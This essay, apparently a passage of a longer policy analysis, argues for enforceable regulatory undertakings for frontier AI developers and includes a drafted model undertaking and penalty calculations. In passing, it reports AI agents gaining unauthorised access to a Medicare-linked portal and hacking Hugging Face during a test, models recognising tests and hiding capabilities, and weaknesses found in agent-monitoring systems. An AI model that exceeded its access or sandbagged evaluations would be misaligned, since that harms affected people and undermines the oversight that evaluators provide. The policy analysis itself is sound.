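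The regulator doesn't have to suspect a contravention, but the undertaking has to serve a specific legal rule. This trigger is narrower than APRA's, so the wording of any AI statute would largely determine what an undertaking could contain.

Australia now plans such a statute. In December 2025 the government decided to rely mainly on existing laws, but it changed course after June 2026, when an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, the public health insurance system. On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced mandatory safeguards and a new regulator. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that frontier AI companies will have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and quickly notify the government of incidents.

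The regulator will be able to enforce "significant penalties". A review of the Medicare breach also recommended criminal penalties for the worst failures to comply, and Albanese said the government had accepted all 18 of its recommendations. If Parliament creates such offences, the new regulator might be able to accept undertakings in place of prosecution, as workplace safety regulators do.

Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, expects a bill in early 2027, but according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026), the government has not set a date. It also has not announced whether the regulator will be able to accept undertakings.

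If the statute applied Part 6 to the duties described so far, a developer could give a binding promise about evaluators' access or security. A promise to stop training at a capability threshold would have a weaker legal basis, because none of those duties clearly requires a developer to stop. Parliament could fix this by also requiring each developer to follow its own safety policy, as SB 53 does, or by imposing a broad duty to prevent catastrophic harm.

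Part 7 of the same Act could provide some leverage, because it lets a court grant an injunction, including a temporary one, against a company that proposes to break an enforceable rule. A regulator could seek an injunction to delay a model's release and then accept an undertaking in return for ending the case. X gave its undertaking in Ireland within days of a similar application.

### Developers with few assets in the country

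Most frontier developers are based in the United States or China, but Australian law can still apply to them. The ACCC sued Valve, an American company that sells video games online, over its refund policies. Valve argued that it did not do business in Australia, but it had about 2.2 million Australian accounts, and in 2016 the Federal Court fined it A$3 million.

Enforcing an order abroad is much harder. In 2021 the Australian privacy regulator ordered Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, to delete its images of Australians. Clearview challenged the order and later dropped its appeal. In 2024 the regulator decided that pursuing the company further was not worth the resources. It had not publicly confirmed that Clearview had deleted the images.

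A court may also limit an order because other countries would not respect it. In May 2024 the Federal Court refused to extend an order requiring X to hide a video of a Sydney stabbing from users worldwide. The judge had evidence that an American court was very unlikely to enforce the order.

An undertaking solves part of this problem, because the developer can agree in writing to accept the Australian court's authority and appoint someone in Australia to receive legal documents. But American courts generally do not enforce foreign fines, and most states' laws on recognising foreign judgments cover only certain awards of money. An Australian order to run a safety test would therefore be hard to enforce in California. Its force would come mainly from the developer having customers, staff or property in Australia.

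The new regulator's most useful leverage would probably be control over access to the Australian market. EconoTimes describes the planned duties as applying to companies "seeking to operate" in the country. If the regulator could suspend companies that did not comply, it could offer to let them keep operating under an undertaking while they fixed the problem. But Australia has only about 28 million people, so a developer might leave the country rather than delay a model worldwide. The United States and the EU could make the same threat much more convincingly.

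### The United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) uses consent orders, not undertakings. It can act against deceptive business practices, including false claims about safety, but must first have reason to believe that a company has broken the law. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but once an order is in place, it can seek more than US$50,000 for each violation of it. Facebook paid US$5 billion in 2019 to settle allegations that it had broken an earlier privacy order.

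FTC orders commonly last 20 years, but they can end much sooner if the agency's priorities change. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, an AI writing service, about a year after issuing it, citing the Trump administration's AI policy. An undertaking has the same weakness, because a regulator can consent to its withdrawal.

State attorneys general have something closer to an undertaking. In New York, the attorney general can accept an "assurance of discontinuance" instead of suing a company. If the company breaks the assurance, the breach counts as proof of the original violation unless the company can rebut it. Once the RAISE Act takes effect, the attorney general could presumably settle cases under it this way. A developer that broke its assurance could then face a penalty without the state having to prove the original violation from scratch.

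Texas has already used a similar instrument against an AI company. In 2024 its attorney general alleged that Pieces Technologies had exaggerated the accuracy of the AI tools it sells to hospitals. The company denied wrongdoing but signed an "assurance of voluntary compliance", promising to explain how it calculated its accuracy figures. Both states' instruments depend on an alleged violation.

The federal government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has no such powers. It tests models under voluntary agreements and can offer developers expertise, including access to classified knowledge about weapons. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on reviewing frontier models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that a draft proposed a 90-day review period, which was cut to 30 days in the signed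 version after industry objected. The resulting framework is voluntary (Goryachev 2026, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*).

In September, six AI companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving it legal force. If Congress authorised an agency to accept undertakings, the accord could be a starting point for their terms.

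Without waiting for Congress, the government could buy AI services only from developers that accept binding safety terms. But it can also use its buying power to press developers to weaken their own limits. In February 2026 the Defense Department moved to cut off Anthropic because the company would not drop two restrictions on military use of its models.

### The United Kingdom

British law already contains several kinds of undertaking. Under the *Regulatory Enforcement and Sanctions Act 2008*, a minister can allow a regulator to accept an undertaking from a company that it reasonably suspects of an offence. Once the regulator accepts, nobody can prosecute the company for that conduct.

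The test in consumer law is wider, because an enforcer may accept an undertaking from a company that it believes "is likely to engage" in an unlawful commercial practice (Better Regulation, *Acceptance of undertakings by enforcers*, 2024). The Competition and Markets Authority could use this power to deal with misleading safety claims, backed by the threat of a fine of up to 10 per cent of the company's worldwide turnover.

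British competition law also lets anyone who suffers loss because a company broke its undertaking sue that company, according to provisions reproduced by Better Regulation. The company has a defence if it took all reasonable steps to comply. A similar right in an AI statute could help the victims of an incident such as the Hugging Face hack, but it would not cover a skipped test that had not yet harmed anyone.

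| Body | When it could accept a binding promise | What it could threaten or offer |
|---|---|---|
| ACCC | Any matter within its functions | Penalties for misleading claims |
| Australian privacy regulator | To secure compliance with privacy law | Penalties |
| eSafety Commissioner | To secure compliance with online safety law | Penalties, removal from app stores |
| Planned Australian AI regulator | Not yet announced | Penalties, possibly market access |
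| FTC | Suspected violation | A court case, then fines for breaking the order |
| New York attorney general | Alleged violation | Penalties under the RAISE Act from January 2027 |
| US federal testing body | No statutory power | Expertise and early testing |
| UK Competition and Markets Authority | Actual or likely breach of consumer law | Fines |

### Proposals for binding safety rules

Several recent proposals would give American regulators more leverage. In *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Ayobami (2025) argues that governments should replace developers' own thresholds with standard ones and specify what a developer must do when a model reaches each level. Accredited auditors would check the results, and the regulator could enforce the rules through fines and licences.

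The paper compares this to bank stress tests. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks designed the scenarios they tested themselves against. The Federal Reserve later began to supply them, though banks could still estimate the effects with their own models. An AI regulator could similarly decide what a test must show and let each developer design it.

Ayobami's main complaint about today's policies is that when each developer defines its own thresholds, one company may have to pause while another releases a similar model. Separately negotiated undertakings could preserve those differences unless the regulator insisted on common definitions.

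In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published plans for federal rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's plan was much more specific about overriding state laws than about how to define thresholds, measure capabilities or choose assessors. Anthropic's plan would tie penalties to a company's worldwide revenue and raise them for repeated violations, according to Quartz (2026). It would keep state laws in place unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous.

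Members of Congress have drafted bills as well. A House draft would require outside audits and incident reports, according to EY. Senate negotiators want to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A power to block releases would give a federal regulator something valuable to offer in exchange for an undertaking. But the draft would also override state AI laws, which could remove much of the attorneys general's leverage.

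Amodei's outline of November 2026 has five parts, which Parekh summarises:

- Developers would assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed testers would test models and could block their release or further training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, much as bank supervisors do.
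- Developers would wait before using a significantly stronger model to help build the next one.
- Developers could not train or release models above certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The proposed wait is 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted voluntarily. A regulator could offer to shorten it for a developer that gave an undertaking on security or testing. This would give developers a strong reason to sign even if they had done nothing wrong. It could also tempt the regulator to trade away a useful delay for promises it could not easily check.

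OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal on the same day as Amodei. They want shared limits on how far AI can surpass human intelligence and would require companies to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). As of early December, Congress had enacted none of these ideas.

### Regulatory capture

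Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. He argued that large AI companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while businesses that build many small, specialised models cannot.

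Some critics on the left also worry about the companies' influence. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants the government to regulate AI without leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which weakens Sacks's argument about costs. The argument is weaker still against undertakings, since only the company that signs one has to pay for it. But undertakings could be captured in another way, because a developer negotiates one in private with officials who know less about its models than it does, and the first undertaking could become the standard the regulator expects of everyone else. A leading developer might therefore offer to do what it already does well and leave out its weaknesses. The regulator could reduce this risk by publishing a draft and letting competitors, outside testers and the public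 comment before it accepts.

None of these proposals appears to recommend enforceable undertakings for frontier developers by name. Someone may have done so in a submission to a government inquiry or in a law journal, but the idea is not part of the main debate. Australia's planned AI bill could make undertakings available with only a short provision applying Part 6 of the Regulatory Powers Act.

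## A model undertaking for a frontier developer, clause by clause

A regulator with the legal power and enough leverage would still need a promise that a court could enforce. The draft below turns one promise from Anthropic's safety policy into an undertaking, using ANZ's undertaking to APRA as the template. It is an illustration, and neither Anthropic nor any regulator has proposed it. It would need a statutory provision like section 18A of the Banking Act, but covering frontier AI.

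The promise, from version 3.4 of the policy, concerns outside review of Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic still listed that version as current on 2 December 2026. The company says it will "work toward a practice of" seeking such reviews, but its firm commitments are narrower. It must complete an outside review if a report both covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that an outsider could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic's own officers, board or Long-Term Benefit Trust decide whether both conditions apply. The trust can also require a review of any risk report, though that review may be private.

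It is already unclear whether the two conditions require a review. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated research. In November the company told investors that it had met that threshold. But Zinner points out that a technical report dated the day before says that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has not met it. Anthropic could argue that it has no highly capable model and does not have to get a review unless the trust asks for one. It has invited reviews anyway, but a court would struggle to order one on this wording.

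### The promise, the test and the deadline

| Part | Anthropic's policy | Illustrative undertaking |
|---|---|---|
| Recitals | Explain Anthropic's reasoning and call the policy voluntary | The Regulator's functions include promoting safe practices in frontier AI. It is concerned that the Company decides when an outside review is due and may release a model before the reviewer has finished. The Company acknowledges this concern. |
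| Obligation | Complete a review if a report covers a highly capable model and is significantly redacted, or if the trust asks for one | The Company will not release a Covered Model, or put it into General Internal Use, until the Reviewer has reported to the Regulator that the evidence adequately supports the Company's conclusions about the model's risks, or the Regulator has consented in writing. |
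| Test | Anthropic judges the model and the redactions | A Covered Model is any new model that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train, counting any model it was built from, together with the tools the Company offers for it. A model is exempt if the Reviewer certifies that its risks do not significantly exceed those of a model already reviewed. |
| Deadline | Send the report to reviewers within a week of sending it to the board, and ask for comments within 30 days | The Company will give the Reviewer its full risk report, and the same access to the model as its own safety staff, at least 60 days before the planned release or General Internal Use. |

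The recitals connect the promise to a concern within the regulator's functions, because a judge may refuse to enforce a term that has little to do with that concern or those functions. ANZ's recitals do this by setting out APRA's concerns since 2018. The words about tools are meant to close the kind of loophole that the supermarkets found in their fuel undertakings.

The draft goes further than Anthropic's policy by delaying a release until the outside review is finished. Anthropic says it will try to work towards finishing that review before its board considers the report, but it does not promise to delay a release. A regulator could make the existing promise enforceable without adding a delay, but the reviewer might then describe a serious danger in a model that millions of people were already using.

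Sixty days is a guess based on recent experience. Anthropic published its last risk report on 14 August 2026. The evaluator METR reviewed two of its sections, publishing one review after 67 days and the other after 83. METR might have worked faster under a deadline, and the later review was part of a much larger investigation, but 30 days looks short. Under the draft, a company would gain nothing by handing over incomplete evidence, because the ban on release ends only when the reviewer reports or the regulator consents.

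The reviewer has to decide whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion, which is different from whether the conclusion is true. For example, in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), METR agreed that the risk was very low but did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported that claim. The evidence included a staff survey, which METR considered weak because of its sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

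Under the draft, Anthropic would have had to improve its evidence or ask the regulator for consent, even if the reviewer agreed that the model was safe. A regulator would find it hard to supervise a reviewer who could approve a model on instinct. The regulator could still consent if the gap in the evidence was minor.

### The reviewer, the reports and the redactions

| Part | Anthropic's policy | Illustrative undertaking |
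|---|---|---|
| Independent reviewer | Anthropic chooses, with its trust's approval. The reviewer may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. | The Company will appoint a Reviewer that the Regulator has approved, under a contract requiring it to work for the Regulator as well. The Reviewer must earn less than a tenth of its income from the Company and do no other paid work for it in the two years before or after a review. |
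| Reports | A risk report every three to six months, and an outside check of procedures about once a year | The Company will have the Reviewer report to the Regulator every three months on whether it has kept each clause. The Company will report any breach within two business days of discovering it. |
| Attestation | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk report | Before each release, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer will both sign a statement that the Reviewer received everything it asked for and that the model is the version it reviewed. |
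| Publicity and redactions | Anthropic discloses each redaction and aims to give a brief reason | The Regulator intends to publish this undertaking and the Reviewer's reports. The Company may ask it to remove details that would help someone cause serious harm, steal a model or copy trade secrets. The Company will let the Reviewer say publicly whether the missing details affect its conclusions. |

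ANZ's undertaking says that APRA "intends to" publish it, and the draft uses the same wording because a regulator will not normally accept a term that binds the regulator. The attestation requires both signatures, whereas one person may be able to give ANZ's alone. It also covers the version of the model, because a developer might otherwise keep training the model after the review and release a more capable version.

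Redactions would probably cause the most argument. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access to private data. It then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions and a table describing the evidence it was and was not able to discuss. Readers could see roughly what was missing but could not check METR's reasoning.

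Anthropic's reason is serious, because publishing a faster way to train AI could increase the danger the review is meant to reduce. The draft therefore allows redactions, but the regulator sees the full text first and then decides what may be redacted. Under Anthropic's policy, the reviewer may publicly disagree with a redaction but can't reverse it.

### Who could do the reviewing

Anthropic's policy acknowledges that there are "no well-established organizations or procedures" for this kind of review and calls it an experiment. The supply of reviewers has improved since. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company began giving a METR team access like an employee's in October 2026 and was also working with the evaluator SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let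 METR examine their most capable internal models.

The industry still has far too few reviewers. METR's *Updates* page lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. If the twelve companies with frontier safety policies each released three covered models a year, reviewers would have to complete 36 reviews a year. METR raised about US$71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, so it can expand. But even with that money, it will take time to find or train people who know how to test for dangerous capabilities and do not want to work for a developer.

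External reviewers are becoming more independent of developers, but from a low base. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the danger of Anthropic's models acting against human wishes. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It did neither, and METR, the reviewer, changed none of its conclusions. But a reviewer that needs the company's permission to publish may soften its criticism in advance. METR also relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and expected different terms in future.

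The draft allows no veto. Its limit on income would be harder to meet, because a small evaluator may have only a few possible clients. A large consultancy could meet it easily but might hope to sell the developer other services, so the draft bans other paid work. That ban could exclude some of the best candidates. If an AI regulator rejected nominees as often as the ANAO's audit found ASIC did, it might run out of candidates.

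A reviewer with deep access would also become a target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to publicly available models, and in the other they probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. The regulator should still set security standards in the reviewer's contract, because leaking a model during a review would do more harm than skipping the review.

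### Changing, ending and breaking the undertaking

| Part | Anthropic's policy | Illustrative undertaking |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust | The Company may change this undertaking only with the Regulator's written consent, and will send the Reviewer's opinion with each request. No change will apply to a model that the Reviewer is already examining. A change to the Company's policy does not change this undertaking. |
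| Expiry | No end date, but Anthropic may amend the policy at any time | This undertaking ends after five years, or earlier if a law requires an equivalent review. It continues to cover any model that the Company began training before it ended. |
| Breach | Anthropic investigates reports from staff and may tell the public | The Company will withdraw a model released in breach within 48 hours and keep it withdrawn until it complies. It will keep weekly accounts for each Covered Model so that a court can calculate its gain. The Regulator may also apply to the court or use any other power. |

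The last sentence of the variation clause fills a gap in ANZ's undertaking, which does not clearly require APRA's consent for changes to the bank's plan other than to its deadlines. The last sentence of the expiry clause prevents a developer from starting to train a dangerous model in the undertaking's final month and releasing it unreviewed the month after.

Five years is a long time in AI. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the length of software task models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. The fixed figure of 10<sup>26</sup> operations might soon miss dangerous models, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. The regulator could not lower the figure later without the company's agreement, so it should negotiate a schedule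 of reductions at the start. For example, if efficiency improved threefold each year, the figure could fall by two-thirds each year.

The promise to withdraw a model gives a court something precise to order, and withdrawal stops the company from earning more from the breach. This would not work for a developer that publishes its model weights, because people who have downloaded the weights can keep using them. For such a developer, the regulator would need to rely on the review before release.

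### How large a penalty would need to be

Suppose a developer releases a model six weeks early by skipping the review, and earns an extra US$50 million a week as a result. Both figures are invented. Its gain, *G*, is US$300 million. Let *p* be the probability that the regulator finds out, sues and wins.

If the court can only take back the gain, the developer's expected loss is *pG*. With a *p* of 60 per cent, that is US$180 million, so on average the developer keeps US$120 million. For any *p* below 100 per cent, *pG* is less than *G*, so a developer that cared only about money would break the promise.

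A further penalty, *F*, changes this if the expected loss exceeds the gain:

*p*(*G* + *F*) > *G*

Subtracting *pG* from both sides and dividing by *p* gives the size of the penalty needed:

*F* > *G*(1 − *p*) / *p*

| Probability of being caught and losing in court | Expected loss without a penalty | Penalty needed, more than |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | US$285 million | US$16 million |
| 60% | US$180 million | US$200 million |
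| 50% | US$150 million | US$300 million |
| 20% | US$60 million | US$1.2 billion |

The invented gain is not absurdly large. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about US$11.56 billion, or about US$890 million a week, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), an article on its stock market filing. An extra US$50 million would add less than 6 per cent to a week's revenue. It would be a larger share of operating profit, which averaged about US$75 million a week.

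A penalty of US$1 million, the maximum for one violation of California's SB 53, would deter this breach only if *p* were above 99.6 per cent. A cap based on revenue would work better but could lag behind a fast-growing company's current revenue. For example, three per cent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of US$4.59 billion is about US$138 million, which would deter the breach only if *p* were above about 69 per cent. For such companies, a legislature could base the cap on revenue from the most recent quarter.

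A court may also recover less than the full gain under section 18A, because it has to decide how much of the gain is reasonably attributable to the breach. If it recovers only a share *k*, the penalty has to exceed *G*(1/*p* − *k*). With *p* at 60 per cent and *k* at one half, that threshold is US$350 million instead of US$200 million. The weekly accounts in the draft are meant to keep *k* close to one.

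Three other consequences might deter the developer, with or without a fine. Bad publicity could drive away customers and investors. At a *p* of 60 per cent, the bad publicity would have to cost the developer more than US$200 million to replace the fine entirely. The developer would owe no compensation if the unreviewed model hurt nobody, and after a catastrophe the claims could exceed everything the company owns. Contempt of court can bring severe penalties, but only for disobeying an existing court order, so it deters a second breach much more than the first.

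A fast response can deter a breach as much as a fine can. If the regulator noticed the release at once and a court had the model withdrawn after a week, the developer's gain would fall from US$300 million to US$50 million. Good drafting also raises *p*. A model's release is public, and the regulator knows whether it has received the reviewer's report, so a breach of that clause would be hard to hide.

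Some breaches would be hard even for the developer to notice. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) states that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on conversations in the systems it used to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access to these systems and produced around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging, so nobody reviewed this traffic. Anthropic later searched it with another model, which flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the models.

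Anthropic disclosed this itself, and no fine could have deterred a mistake the company did not know it was making. But a fine would give a company more reason to look for such mistakes. A regulator could also ask for an extra promise that is easy to keep, such as sending a harmless test message through every system each week to check that the filters respond.

### When the tests are unreliable

A capability threshold is a poor legal trigger if nobody can measure it well. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if, among other things, AI progress reaches double its earlier rate. In the policy's example, if models normally improve ninefold in a year, counting both computing power and efficiency, doubling the rate means an 81-fold improvement, or two years' progress in one.

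Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. In the policy's example, that range would mean a 17-fold to 729-fold improvement in a year. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's position was that it had crossed the threshold only on the basis of models it expected to build. A judge could not easily say that either was wrong, let alone fix the date of a breach.

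Better tests may not arrive in time. In February 2026 Anthropic said that ruling out that a model had reached an earlier version of this threshold had become increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. By August, models scored so well on the company's best task-based tests of automated research that the tests could no longer show how much more the models could do, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

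This is why the draft counts computing operations, which a developer can read from its training records. The count is a crude measure of danger and will catch some harmless models, but the reviewer can exempt them. The reviewer, who is better qualified than the court, makes the hard judgement about risk. The court only has to check whether the reviewer made the required finding before the release.

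A model that recognises a test might hide a dangerous ability or behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as limitations that models may recognise tests more often, and have stronger hidden capabilities, than the company believes. A developer could therefore test honestly, see its model pass every test, and still release a dangerous model.

Treating this as a breach would be unfair if the developer had no way of knowing. The draft could instead require the developer to give the reviewer every sign it has found that the model recognises tests, and forbid it to train the model to hide them. The reviewer should also look at records of how the model behaves in ordinary work inside the company, though these are imperfect too. In two three-week exercises in 2026, METR staff found new weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their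 own AI agents. Another research organisation helped with the OpenAI exercise.

If the reviewer still could not tell whether the results were real, it would have to report that the evidence was inadequate. The uncertainty would then count against the developer, which would give it a reason to develop better tests. This rule might also cause a long delay that the developer could not end through its own work, and the regulator would have to decide whether to consent.

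### Competitors, internal models and late requests

Suppose a rival releases a similar model while the reviewer is still working. The draft has no exception for this, so the developer would have to apply for the regulator's consent. The regulator could ask the reviewer to deal with the most serious risks first, or allow a limited release. If the regulator refused, the developer might lose customers to a less careful company, which is the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its promise to pause.

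ANZ's undertaking had no force until APRA accepted it. A clause in an AI developer's undertaking could add a second condition, that the regulator has also accepted similar undertakings from named competitors. Each developer could then sign without fear of being the only one to slow down. But one refusal would keep all the undertakings from starting, and the regulator might have no power over a foreign rival.

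Models that a company uses only internally are harder to supervise. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed Model 2, which was more capable than its best public model and which it had no plans to release. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that staff were using it heavily to write software and automate engineering. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, but staff can use the model in the meantime.

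The draft covers such a model once it enters General Internal Use. This could mean use by more than 100 people, or any research the model does for more than a day without a person approving its steps. The company would need to be able to test the model before then, or the reviewer would have nothing to examine. But OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during a test, so this exception for testing should apply only to tests cut off from the internet.

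Outsiders cannot see a breach of this clause, so the chance of detecting one might be closer to 20 per cent than 95, and the penalty would need to be very large. A reviewer with an employee's access could raise that chance by checking each week which models were using the company's computers.

The most predictable request to vary the undertaking is one made just before a launch. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects developers to change or otherwise ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He would prefer them to honour thresholds even when they think a case should not count.

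Under the draft, the developer could ask to vary the undertaking, but the variation would not apply to a model already with the reviewer. This removes most of the benefit of a late request and protects officials from pressure in the last days before a launch. The regulator could still consent to the release of a particular model, such as one that fixes a dangerous fault in an older version. It should publish its reasons, because frequent consents would in effect vary the undertaking.

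### Would developers promise less?

The strongest objection is that developers will promise less if a court can hold them to their promises. A developer pays nothing to publish an ambitious goal, but the 60-day wait in the draft could cost it about US$430 million per model, at an invented cost of US$50 million a week. Its lawyers would have good reason to ask for a shorter wait, a narrower definition and more exceptions.

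Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, welcomed the end of some old requirements that he felt were "distorting our safety efforts" (*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice, but it worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

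Karnofsky's concern is a reason to choose the promises carefully. Anthropic found that testing every three months led to rushed work, and a court order to keep that schedule would have made things worse. A developer under an undertaking could ask the regulator to vary it in such a case, and the regulator would have little reason to refuse if the reviewer agreed.

Unenforceable promises are also worth less than the objection implies. In the version of its policy that took effect in May 2025, Anthropic said that if it could not immediately give a model the stronger safeguards it needed, it would act promptly to reduce the risk to acceptable levels in the meantime. Nine months later it rewrote the policy, weakening its promises and dropping its commitment to pause, even though no court could have enforced the old version.

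Voluntary and enforceable promises are best compared by what they achieve after allowing for the chance that the developer drops them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer voluntarily promises to wait 60 days before every release but keeps the promise only 40 per cent of the time. The average wait is 24 days. If it instead makes an enforceable promise to wait 30 days and keeps it 95 per cent of the time, the average is 28.5 days. The shorter, enforceable promise does slightly better, and the real difference is probably larger, because a developer is most likely to drop a voluntary promise when competition is fierce and its models are advancing fastest.

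The voluntary promise would work better if the developer kept it 60 per cent of the time, because the average wait would then be 36 days. A regulator should therefore refuse an undertaking that is much weaker than what the developer already does.

Developers could also keep their ambitious goals outside the undertaking. Anthropic has a public roadmap of safety goals that it does not treat as hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal method of getting around its own filters that worked at least as well as everyone in its public bounty program combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives a target date of 1 January 2027 and reports that the company finished in October 2026. Anthropic had only moderate confidence of success when it set this goal, and might never have announced the goal if failure meant going to court.

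An undertaking would set minimum terms, and the company's voluntary policy could go further. This is better than leaving everything to the company, as long as the regulator decides how low the minimum can be. Mowshowitz doubted that Anthropic's current policy would make the company do what it recommends for the whole industry, and a regulator could turn some of those recommendations into minimum terms.

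But a developer can refuse to sign, so a regulator without leverage would have to accept whatever the developer offered, and the objection would then be largely right. A legislature could avoid this by setting minimum requirements in a statute, such as a review of every covered model before release. Undertakings could then cover the details that differ between companies, such as who reviews the model and what the reviewer may publish.
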